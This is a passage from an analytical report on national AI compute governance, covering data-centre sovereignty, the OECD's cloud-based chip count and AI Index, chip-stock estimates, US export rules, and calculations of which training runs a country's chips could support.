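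At the ownership level, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualified as sovereign, because a domestic company ran data centres on domestic soil. The researchers caution that this partly reflects their choice of large providers, since smaller local ones may also add useful capacity. Even the third level is a simplification, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that American companies sell. In the podcast *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy*, Ranjan and Hawkins (2025) discuss why it is misleading to treat sovereignty as something a country either has or lacks. A government worried about sudden shortages might care most about location, while one worried about foreign surveillance would care more about the owner.

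### When two governments have authority over one data centre

International law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad as well as activity on its territory. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets US law enforcement demand data from an American company wherever the data are stored. China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. According to *Sovereign Compute*, in the newsletter ciphertalk, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data stored in France would be kept from the American authorities.

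*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) criticises the 2024 census for considering only territorial jurisdiction. This is a little harsh, because Lehdonvirta and colleagues had named the provider's nationality as an important issue they had not studied. But Richardson and colleagues went further and estimated how much it matters. They compiled public reports on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. Since few projects disclose their chips, they used the amount invested as a stand-in for computing capacity.

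American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the investment. For projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total, though this is probably too low because China discloses so little. Domestic operators accounted for 11%.

The researchers then estimated how much of the world's capacity American law might reach. They took a figure from Synergy Research Group that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and added the American-operated share of the rest:

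54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

This estimate is rough. The missing Chinese data could make it too high, but it could also be too low, because 36% of the investment had no identified operator and the formula counts all of it as beyond American reach. If those projects had the same mix of operators as the others, the American share abroad would be 75% and the total would be nearly 90%. Investment is also an inconsistent measure of the number of chips, because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts.

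Even 90% would measure legal claims, which are weaker than control. When a host state and an operator's home state give conflicting orders, the outcome depends on which of them can enforce its order, on the company's cooperation and on any agreement between the two governments. Under foreign ownership, the host keeps its power to enter the building, but a second government gains a way to demand records from the operator or tell it to drop a customer. That can help oversight if the two governments want the same thing, since cloud providers could keep records for both. If they disagree, the company may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

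Some governments are now trying to prevent foreign governments from having power over data centres on their territory. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* finds that many countries now insist on full operational control, and in some cases majority local ownership, in addition to local data centres and strong security. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of required European ownership and localisation, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

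American companies have responded with "sovereign" products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines those of NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and finds that they give customers more control over computing infrastructure and data. But they can also deepen customers' reliance on the sellers. CIO Dive reports, for example, that a country that builds on NVIDIA's products would find it costly to switch to AMD or Intel. CNAS similarly argues that national data centres replace dependence on American clouds with dependence on another layer of American technology.

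### Power over chips and markets

A state that controls the supply of chips can affect data centres that it has no right to inspect. In the data compiled by Richardson and colleagues, every AI project abroad for which GPU information was available used American designs. The United States can therefore influence a project before it begins, by allowing or refusing the sale of chips. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to NVIDIA and Microsoft products, according to The Decoder.

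The census found no public cloud in China offering the H100, which is some evidence that export controls work, but it cannot show that China had no H100s. TIME cites reports of a black market for smuggled chips, and one expert in the census thought these would go into private clusters, because a public cloud that openly offered them would risk its other business with NVIDIA. Export controls are also much less effective once a chip has been delivered. The government with the most influence may then be the operator's home state or the host state.

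The United States can also act through the developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* argues that Australia should respond with domestic data centres under Australian control and with models that do not depend on a foreign provider. Such models are essential because the order applied to Anthropic itself, so data centres in Australia would not have kept its models available there.

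A government with a large market has power over developers even if its territory hosts few chips. In the 2023 census, EU members had nine of the 101 cloud regions with GPUs. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, and few developers would give up the EU's customers to avoid the Act. A small country lacks this leverage because developers would lose few customers by leaving. Territorial control would therefore be most valuable to small countries, but many of them have no AI chips.

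A country that attracts data centres can bargain with the companies that want to build them. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes that Australia let American companies expand their data centres there only if they commit to giving Australians access to AI. Janet Egan of CNAS told Walker (2026), in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, that hosting training would give Australia more leverage than hosting inference. Although training is easier to move, this could be true because a developer that has committed its next model to one very large cluster may have nowhere else to run it for many months. Before construction starts, the developer can still choose another country if Australia asks for too much. Egan thought Australia had "a month or months, rather than a year" to act.

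## The OECD's cloud method, live data and AI Index

A government needs up-to-date information about the chips on its territory if it wants to bargain over data centres or enforce its rules inside them. The 2023 census was a single snapshot, and cloud providers often change what they rent out, so the OECD worked with the census team on a repeatable method. Celine Caira and Lucia Russo of the OECD joined the three original researchers, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues published the method on 29 October 2025 as a working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. The OECD has since automated the count on its website, OECD.AI. The team also intended the data for the OECD.AI Index, a comparison of members' AI policies published in February 2026.

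### The October 2025 working paper

The 2023 blueprint told governments to measure how much AI compute they had but gave no method. The working paper provides a method for measuring one part of it, the chips that public cloud providers rent out.

The working paper uses the same method as the 2023 census. The researchers record which AI chips each cloud region offers, based on providers' public pages, then count the regions in each country. The working paper extends this method to nine providers. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* lists them as the original six American and Chinese companies plus Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

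The country results that the OECD presented with the paper come from its census, which the OECD calls a pilot study. The later sovereignty study by Hawkins and colleagues is a better guide to what the nine-provider count produces, since it used the same method and companies. ITPro reports that South Africa was the only African country where the study found AI chips.

The OECD puts the nine providers' share of global public cloud spending at over 70%. This is good coverage of the cloud market, but much of that spending goes on storage, databases and web hosting, so the nine could have considerably more or less than 70% of the AI chips that customers can rent. For example, a specialised company that rents out only AI clusters might have a small share of cloud spending but a large share of the newest accelerators.

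The OECD chose public clouds over government-funded facilities and private clusters for much the same reasons as the census team: many kinds of customer can rent from them, and AI developers rely on them heavily. It also chose them because they are more transparent and easier to measure.

The practical reason for exclusion is clearly right for private clusters, but for government machines it depends on what one wants to know. Operators of national supercomputers often publish their exact chip counts, while public cloud providers publish which chips they offer and where, but not how many. The OECD therefore chose the source with better data on location but none on quantity. Leaving out public supercomputers makes little difference to Britain's total, but it excludes Finland's LUMI, and Finland appeared in the 2023 census without any GPUs.

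Customers can use a cloud from anywhere, so the OECD also had to explain why the location of the chips matters. Nearby data centres respond faster, and data centres can bring jobs and investment. The OECD's third reason is compute governance. In its words, "Physical jurisdiction over compute infrastructure enables governments to enforce regulatory standards". Lehdonvirta and colleagues had made this argument for territorial control in 2024. It goes further than the blueprint, which did not cover how governments might use their data centres to regulate AI. But the OECD lists it under securing access to compute, and has not proposed any indicator of what developers do with the chips.

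### The automated count on OECD.AI

The working paper's method requires a person to read through web pages. The live version on OECD.AI uses software to query each provider's application programming interface (API), which lets customers' programs list and rent machines. Some providers require an account or an access key, but the OECD uses no confidential data, so another researcher could run the same queries and check the results.

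The software first retrieves each provider's cloud regions and the availability zones within them. Each zone contains one or more data centres and is the smallest location a customer can choose. For each zone, the software then lists the "instances" on offer, which are machines with a set amount of memory, a certain processor and sometimes a particular type of GPU. The OECD uses this list to identify which chip models customers can rent in each zone.

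The next step is to assign each chip model to one of four tiers, according to the kinds of AI work it can do.

| Tier | AI work the chip can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | NVIDIA A40, A100, H100 and B300; AMD MI300X; Amazon Trainium2; Google TPU v7 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | NVIDIA V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | NVIDIA T4; Amazon Inferentia2 |
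| 4 | None | NVIDIA P100 and M60 |

The OECD then assigns each zone the tier of its best chip. A zone with one H100 and thousands of T4s is in Tier 1, as is a zone with thousands of H100s. Zones without any GPU form a fifth category. The OECD then counts the zones in each country and calculates the share in each tier.

Counting zones instead of regions gives a more detailed picture. If only one of a region's three zones offers H100s, the older method records one region with training chips, while the new one records one Tier 1 zone out of three. The change seldom affects which countries are recorded as having AI chips, because the zones of a region are normally close together. The old and new totals are not comparable, but readers could easily compare them by mistake because the OECD's page on AI compute was still describing the count of cloud regions in September 2026.

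Covering more kinds of chip is a bigger improvement. The 2023 census checked for five NVIDIA models, while the live data include chips from AMD and Intel and the accelerators that Amazon, Google and Tencent design for themselves. Google trains its own models on TPUs, so the census missed an important part of the supply by leaving them out. The software also found NVIDIA's A800, the version of the A100 made for China, in at least one zone. None of the six providers offered it in 2023.

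### Missing providers and debatable tiers

The live data cover seven providers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale. The working paper also covered Huawei, Hetzner and OVHcloud, but not Baidu. In April 2026 the OECD was still promising to include Huawei, CoreWeave and Oracle in future updates.

The omissions of Huawei, CoreWeave and Oracle are serious. Huawei runs a cloud and also designs China's leading domestic AI chips, none of which appears in the OECD's list. CoreWeave specialises in providing AI clusters, and it and Oracle both rent very large amounts of computing to OpenAI. Anyone using the data to find where developers might train frontier models would therefore miss some of the most likely places. The loss of Hetzner and OVHcloud matters less for the world total but more for Europe, where the Swiss company Exoscale is now the only local provider in the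 data. A country whose only AI cloud belonged to OVHcloud would appear in the data to have no AI cloud.

The tiers are a reasonable guide to what customers use each chip for today, but a poor one to what it can do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, which the OECD puts in Tier 2, for chips it classes as unable to do training. The P100 is in Tier 4, for chips classed as unable to do any AI work, yet in 2017 Google researchers used eight of them to train the first transformer, the design behind today's language models. The OECD based the tiers on documented capabilities and expert advice, but its method page does not give a minimum speed or memory for each. It also lists Google's TPU v3 twice, apparently in two different tiers.

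Tier 1 is very broad as a result. NVIDIA rates the A40 at about 150 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, only about a fifth more than the V100 in the tier below. The B300, also in Tier 1, is around 15 times as fast as the A40. If a provider replaced every A40 in a country with a B300, the country's tier figures would not change.

### Two invented countries

The OECD's main indicator is a simple fraction:

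share of zones in a tier = zones in that tier ÷ all zones in the country

Two invented countries show what it leaves out. Country A has one availability zone, where a provider rents out eight A40s. Country B has ten zones. Six of them have 100,000 H100s between them, and the other four have no Tier 1 chips.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Availability zones | 1 | 10 |
| Zones with Tier 1 chips | 1 | 6 |
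| Number of Tier 1 chips | 8 | 100,000 |
| Combined peak speed (16-bit) | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s |
| Share of zones in Tier 1 | 100% | 60% |

Country A scores much higher, although country B's chips have more than 80,000 times the combined speed. At a third of their peak speed, the eight A40s would need almost 800 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Country B's chips could reach it in about three and a half days if their owners managed to link them all.

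The share can also move in the wrong direction. If a provider opened a second zone in country A with only ordinary servers, the country would gain computing power but its score would fall to 50%. If providers in country B closed the four zones without Tier 1 chips, its score would rise to 100%, though it would have fewer machines. Providers divide their regions into zones mainly to keep a fault in one place from interrupting service everywhere, which has very little to do with how much AI compute a country has.

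There is some reason to use a share, because raw counts favour large countries and comparing Estonia's count with that of the United States is of little use to an Estonian ministry. But dividing by the number of zones does not adjust for the size of the country. Tier 1 zones per million people would do that better. This measure would still ignore the number of chips, but a new zone could never lower a country's score.

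The OECD's second indicator, which counts the zones that offer each chip model, is more useful than the first. The OECD calls these figures "counts of specific GPU models", which readers could easily mistake for counts of chips. If 200 zones offer the H100, the figure is 200 whether each zone has eight H100s or 20,000. Readers can still use the indicator to distinguish zones with B300s from zones with nothing newer than an A40, a difference the tiers don't show.

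The OECD warns on its method page that the data show availability, not quantity, and that providers do not disclose capacity through their public interfaces. Other people's summaries of the results tend to omit this warning. OODA Loop, for instance, describes the working paper's method as using the availability of accelerators as a proxy for national capacity, and reports as a finding that the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute. That is very probably true, but a count of cloud regions cannot establish it. The summary of the OECD Secretary-General's speech in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* also describes the OECD as monitoring the distribution of AI compute "capacity".

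### How well the method serves its purpose

The OECD designed the count to help policymakers compare their domestic infrastructure with that of other countries and find gaps. It does this quite well for a country with little or no AI compute. A minister can see whether a local start-up can rent a modern chip without sending its data abroad, and whether start-ups in neighbouring countries can do the same. Collecting this information costs very little and does not depend on companies filling in a questionnaire.

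The cloud method is also much better than the Top500 supercomputer ranking, which the OECD used as a substitute in 2023. The cloud data cover commercial machines that would never appear in the Top500, and they distinguish chips that developers use for AI from other chips.

The method is much less helpful to a country that already has several Tier 1 zones. Such a country needs to know whether it has enough chips, which was the blueprint's second question, and it cannot learn that from a list of the chip models on offer. An instance in a provider's catalogue may be fully booked for months or too expensive for a university. The blueprint treated price and access as part of a national plan, but the OECD's cloud indicators cover neither.

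The OECD also cautions against treating a high score as a policy goal. Instead of attracting a large data centre, a government might sensibly share a regional facility, rent compute abroad or buy many small machines for teaching. The country could then serve its researchers well and still have few Tier 1 zones.

For oversight, the method is most useful as a directory. An authority could use the same interfaces to list the zones within its borders where customers can rent B300s, and it would know whom to contact because the software queries each provider separately. Publishing the provider alongside the location would take the OECD little effort and would show which governments might have authority over each zone. But the directory covers only what providers offer to ordinary customers. The public catalogue may never include a cluster that a cloud company has built for a single AI developer,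 and it won't include clusters that developers own.

The OECD says it wants to add measures of energy consumption and data-centre capacity. Even rough figures would help distinguish countries with very different amounts of compute. On the assumptions used earlier for a 100 MW site, country B's 100,000 H100s would need about 168 MW, while country A's eight A40s would need a few kilowatts. No plausible error in converting power to chips could reverse that order, though the conversion would be too crude to rank two countries with similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI and others already try to estimate quantity, and The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* includes Epoch AI's figures for national shares of computing power.

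### Compute in the OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI Index is much broader and measures how far the OECD's members have put the 2019 Recommendation on AI into practice. Its five components follow the Recommendation's advice to governments and cover investment in research, an inclusive AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation. The early plans in the OECD's *AI Index* name compute as one of the "essential AI enablers" that existing measures did not capture. They also called for the OECD.AI Index to inform the 2024 review of the Recommendation, but the Index appeared 21 months after the revised text.

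Compute fits most naturally into the component on the AI ecosystem, because that is where the Recommendation deals with infrastructure. Its effect on a country's result depends on how the Index is weighted. The Index has 28 indicators, according to the OECD's technical paper (2026). If all 28 counted equally, a single compute indicator would make up about 3.6% of the total. If the five components counted equally, compute could make up at most a fifth, and only if it were the sole indicator in its component. The OECD's overview page for the Index does not give compute's weight.

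A small weight limits how much a misleading indicator can distort a country's overall score. Suppose the Index used the share of zones in Tier 1, with a weight of 3.6%. Country A's lead of 40 percentage points over country B would then be worth about 1.4 points out of 100. But the small weight also means that a country could double or triple its real capacity with almost no change in its overall score. A planner or regulator interested in compute should look at the underlying data, most of which the OECD makes available separately.

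Before applying any weights, the OECD fills gaps in the data with estimated values, a step called imputation, and then converts all the indicators to a common scale. For compute, imputation is difficult when the software finds no AI chips in a country. Some of these countries have no AI chips in any public cloud, so the correct value is zero. Others may have chips that belong to a provider outside the seven, such as Oracle. Recording zero would be wrong for the second group, but estimating a value would credit the first group with chips they do not have. The OECD can only tell the two groups apart by covering more providers.

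The Index covers only the OECD's 38 members, so it also leaves out several countries that matter for AI compute, including China and the United Arab Emirates, which is building very large data centres. The OECD intends to extend the Index to other countries that have adopted the Recommendation as comparable data become available.

The OECD stresses that the Index is not a ranking and does not measure countries' overall readiness for AI. That fairly describes its purpose, though people are likely to rank countries by any index that gives them comparable scores. The Index also does not measure risk. A country could score well because it has research funding, trained workers and a national AI strategy, whether or not anyone there is training a dangerous model. In the speech that Digital Watch summarises, Cormann presented the Index as a benchmarking tool and discussed risk separately. He said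 that AI incidents and hazards reported in the media had risen from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, which he took as evidence that countries need ways to manage risk.

The OECD plans to update the Index every year. On 2 December 2026 the Index still showed data from 19 February, and the latest paper in the series that included the cloud method was an October report on health care. The next edition may be hard to compare with the first because both the indicators and their data can change, and the OECD advises care in interpreting year-to-year changes. If the OECD adds Huawei, CoreWeave and Oracle to the cloud data before then, the number of Tier 1 zones counted in some countries could rise even if no new chips have been installed there.

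## What a national total of chips can reveal about a single training run

The OECD's cloud data show which chips customers can rent in a country, but not how many there are. Other researchers have tried to estimate the number. With a good enough total, an official could use the formula for training compute to work out how large a model a country's chips could train. This upper limit gives very little information about which models developers actually trained there, and it will be too low if the count misses even one large private cluster.

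### Finding clusters one at a time

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a public dataset of about 500 large AI clusters for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covering systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a cluster had to be on a single campus and, when it started up, have at least 1% of the peak speed of the world's leading system. Lennart Heim, one of the paper's four authors, had helped draft the OECD's blueprint.

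The researchers searched the web for phrases such as "GPU cluster", both in 12-day windows covering the whole period and country by country. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They added machines from the Top500 and from Epoch AI's database of models, and two Chinese-language analysts looked for systems in China. The paper does not explain how the analysts found these systems, because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later removed the information or started serving malware.

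The speed of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, with about half of the growth coming from more chips and half from faster ones. In March 2025 the largest known cluster was xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and a peak of 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two weeks. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, so a government that counts only public machines now misses most of the total.

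Clusters in the United States had about 75% of the computing power and those in China 15%. The size of the American lead depends on the unit. Pilz and colleagues also give totals in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would match a cluster's peak speed. They calculate these from the lowest-precision arithmetic that each chip supports, which favours newer hardware.

| Location | Combined speed in 16-bit arithmetic | H100-equivalents |
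|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 50,000 |

The United States has almost five times as much as China by the first measure and almost eight times as much by the second.

These totals are far too low. The researchers estimate that the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in such clusters, so a country's true total is probably five to ten times as high. Coverage is also uneven. The dataset includes about 43% of Meta's computing power, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It includes between a fifth and a little over a third of all H100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that NVIDIA designed for China.

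Pilz and colleagues trust the country shares more than the totals, partly because they could check the shares against other data. That is reasonable for the United States and China, but for a country with only three or four large clusters, one omission could halve the recorded total.

### Chip sales and satellite images

Epoch AI now estimates the world's stock of AI chips in two ways. For the first, *AI Chip Sales* uses financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out how many accelerators the main designers have sold. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch AI analysis, gives an estimate of 20.2 million for 31 March. This method includes chips that nobody has located, but a world total does not show which country they are in.

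In the second method, Epoch AI searches satellite images, building permits and company statements for large AI data centres, which usually have cooling equipment outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. An analyst counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate the site's cooling capacity, and from that the power its computing equipment can draw. If the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It then converts power to a number of chips, much as in the earlier 100 MW example.

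Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If analysts knew the chip type and estimated that a site held 50,000 H100s, the likely range would be about 36,000 to 70,000. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the cooling model initially gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another.

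The database's coverage has improved quickly. In March 2026 its sites held about 26% of the world's AI compute, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave 44% in September, and the estimate for 3 December was 46%. The 90% confidence interval for the December estimate was 30% to 79%, so for every 100 chips at the known sites, there could be as few as 27 or as many as 233 elsewhere. Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and on large sites, and warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

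Any count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would more than triple between annual surveys.

### An American cap on national totals

The United States came closest to regulating national totals directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies based in 18 allied countries could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The Bureau would normally refuse licences for exports to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.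 Each remaining country had an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027.

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The cap in H100s was therefore:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

A government that offered suitable security assurances could double its country's chip allocation to about 100,000, according to both Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

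TPP partly solves the OECD's problem with units. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but its TPP is the same in both, so switching formats can't inflate a national total. Like FLOP/s, though, TPP doesn't account for memory or the network between chips.

The cap was still a poor measure of how many chips a country had. The Bureau counted the chips it licensed from January 2025, so chips already in the country did not count against the allocation. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count either, so thirty such buyers could have imported about 51,000 chips in a year outside the allocation. The Bureau would have known about many of these orders, because exporters had to send it buyers' certificates and report larger shipments, but it would not have added them to the total.

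The largest exemption was for companies that passed a security review. Each company had its own allocation, which would have risen to about 320,000 H100s per country by 2027, more than six times the country's own cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these chips would not count toward the country's cap. This made sense for export control, since the Bureau had vetted the companies, but it meant that the Bureau's public dashboard, set up to show the TPP licensed to each country, would not have shown how many chips were there.

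The caps had almost no time to work. On 13 May 2025, two days before most compliance duties began, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it, but the announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Commerce formally rescinded it only in late 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

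A later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lets exporters apply to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China if shipments of that product to China and Macau are no more than half of those to American customers. This ceiling rises with American sales, so it does not set a fixed limit on how much compute China can have.

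### From chips to training runs

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% utilisation for large training runs, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range, which gives 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per chip. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the work one chip can do in that time is:

4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

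A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold, would need about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in California and New York, would need about 32,000.

Suppose a country has 50,000 H100s, the number the Diffusion Rule allowed. In 90 days they could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This is enough for one run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with about 18,000 chips left over, or for fifteen runs of 10<sup>25</sup>. The country might also have no large training runs, because it uses the chips to run chatbots or because its universities have divided them up. A national statistician would report 50,000 chips in every case.

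These results depend on the assumptions about the run. The table below shows the effect of changing them.

| Assumptions changed | H100s needed for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | H100s needed for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Most that 50,000 H100s could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 32,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 30% utilisation | 4,300 | 43,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 50% utilisation | 2,600 | 26,000 | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
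| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,600 | 16,000 | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 180 days | 1,600 | 16,000 | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 50% utilisation, 8-bit arithmetic and 180 days | 640 | 6,400 | 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, so the 8-bit row is realistic. The gain may be smaller, though, because memory and networks do not speed up along with the arithmetic.

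The first row gives a typical estimate. To rule out a run, an official has to use the assumptions most favourable to the developer, as in the last row, where the run needs only a fifth as many chips as in the first row. A country with 10,000 H100s could not complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 90 days on the first row's assumptions, but it could complete one in under four months with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

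The Diffusion Rule restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of most closed models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Yet it allowed each capped country 50,000 H100s, which by the same calculation could train such a model in about two months if one developer controlled them all. The Bureau expected leading clusters to keep growing, so a country at the cap would fall further behind the frontier. Even a single exempt order of 1,700 H100s could train a model to the EU's threshold in under six months. The White House said that the great majority of chip orders were small enough to be exempt, especially those that universities, medical institutions and research organisations placed for "clearly innocuous purposes".

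### What a complete total can establish

A complete total is most useful when it is small. If a country has only 500 H100s, they could perform at most about 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 180 days on the most generous assumptions in the table. An official could then be fairly confident that nobody had used them to complete a run above the EU's threshold in that time. Over a full year, the same chips could do twice as much work and exceed the threshold. Pilz and colleagues report that the largest training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, so an official should not assume that every run will end within 90 days.

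A national total becomes less useful for ruling countries out as training methods improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as described earlier, a capability that needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days today would need about 5,300 in a year and 900 in two. Many countries that officials can rule out now would then have enough chips. Kaplan's disclosure that some frontier models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations already makes the 3,200-chip figure more relevant than the 32,000-chip one.

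If the count lists each site separately, inspectors can also use it to decide where to start. Suppose the country's 50,000 H100s are in 103 places: one cluster of 30,000, two of 9,000 and a hundred small sites sharing the remaining 2,000. On the standard assumptions, only the three large clusters could each complete a 10<sup>25</sup> run alone within 90 days. Inspectors could cover nearly all of the chips by concentrating on those three.

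Totals can also help officials check a company's claims. Suppose a developer says it used 10,000 H100s for 90 days to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, half the EU's threshold. At peak speed the chips could have done about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the claim implies a utilisation of only 6%. That is low enough to justify asking for the training logs, but it doesn't prove the developer is hiding anything, because the chips might have spent most of the period on experiments or other models.

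The check can prove a declared figure wrong only when the figure is too high. If the same developer claimed 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the chips would have had to run at more than three times their 8-bit peak, which is impossible. But developers trying to avoid regulation have a reason to understate their training compute, and a chip count can only raise suspicion that a figure is too low.

### Owners, users and split runs

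A national total does not show which developer is using the chips, and even a list of owners may not. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a competitor, as the user. If SpaceXAI leased the site to another developer, the American total would stay the same.

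American export officials have run into the same difficulty, because a customer in one country can rent chips in another. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. A count of chips in Malaysia would include those in a data centre serving only a Chinese developer, but it would not show the link to that developer, which the rule is meant to control.

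Knowing who uses the chips does not reveal what they are used for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates the compute available to five leading developers, but combines research, training and inference. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter from May 2026, gives a figure of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, converted from the total power capacity that the company had disclosed. On the standard assumptions, that would be enough for more than fifty runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP every 90 days. OpenAI did not necessarily carry out that many, because much of its compute serves users or supports research. The newsletter also says that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

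The limit is probably far above actual use, even at the largest training clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that the biggest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the computing speed that the largest known training runs required. This comparison leaves out experiments before the final run, which used some of the spare capacity. Still, anyone who estimated a cluster's largest model from its maximum capacity would probably guess much too high, as Kaplan says outsiders have typically done with Claude.

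A run split across borders raises the opposite problem, because it may be possible even when each country's limit, correctly calculated, seems to rule it out. Suppose three neighbouring countries each have 12,000 H100s. On the standard assumptions, none could host a 10<sup>26</sup> run in 90 days. A developer that linked all 36,000 chips could complete one in that time if the connections were fast enough to keep utilisation near 40%.

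OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Pilz and colleagues expect this to become more common as single sites run short of power, and suggest that analysts may have to measure a company's total compute instead of its largest cluster. A regulator would then have to add up all the compute a developer can use, across countries and data center owners, and national totals cannot provide that figure.

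### When a private cluster is missing

The upper limit holds only if the count is complete. Suppose a government lists 2,000 H100s in universities and public clouds. These could complete about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days, so a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run in that time appears impossible. But if the government missed a company's private cluster of 32,000 H100s, the country could complete more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 17 times the calculated limit.

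Pilz and colleagues found clusters in the EU equivalent to 50,000 H100s, enough for one 10<sup>26</sup> run in 90 days on the standard assumptions. If their data cover the same share of capacity in the EU as they estimate for the world, 10% to 20%, the true EU total is between 250,000 and 500,000, enough for seven to fifteen such runs at once.

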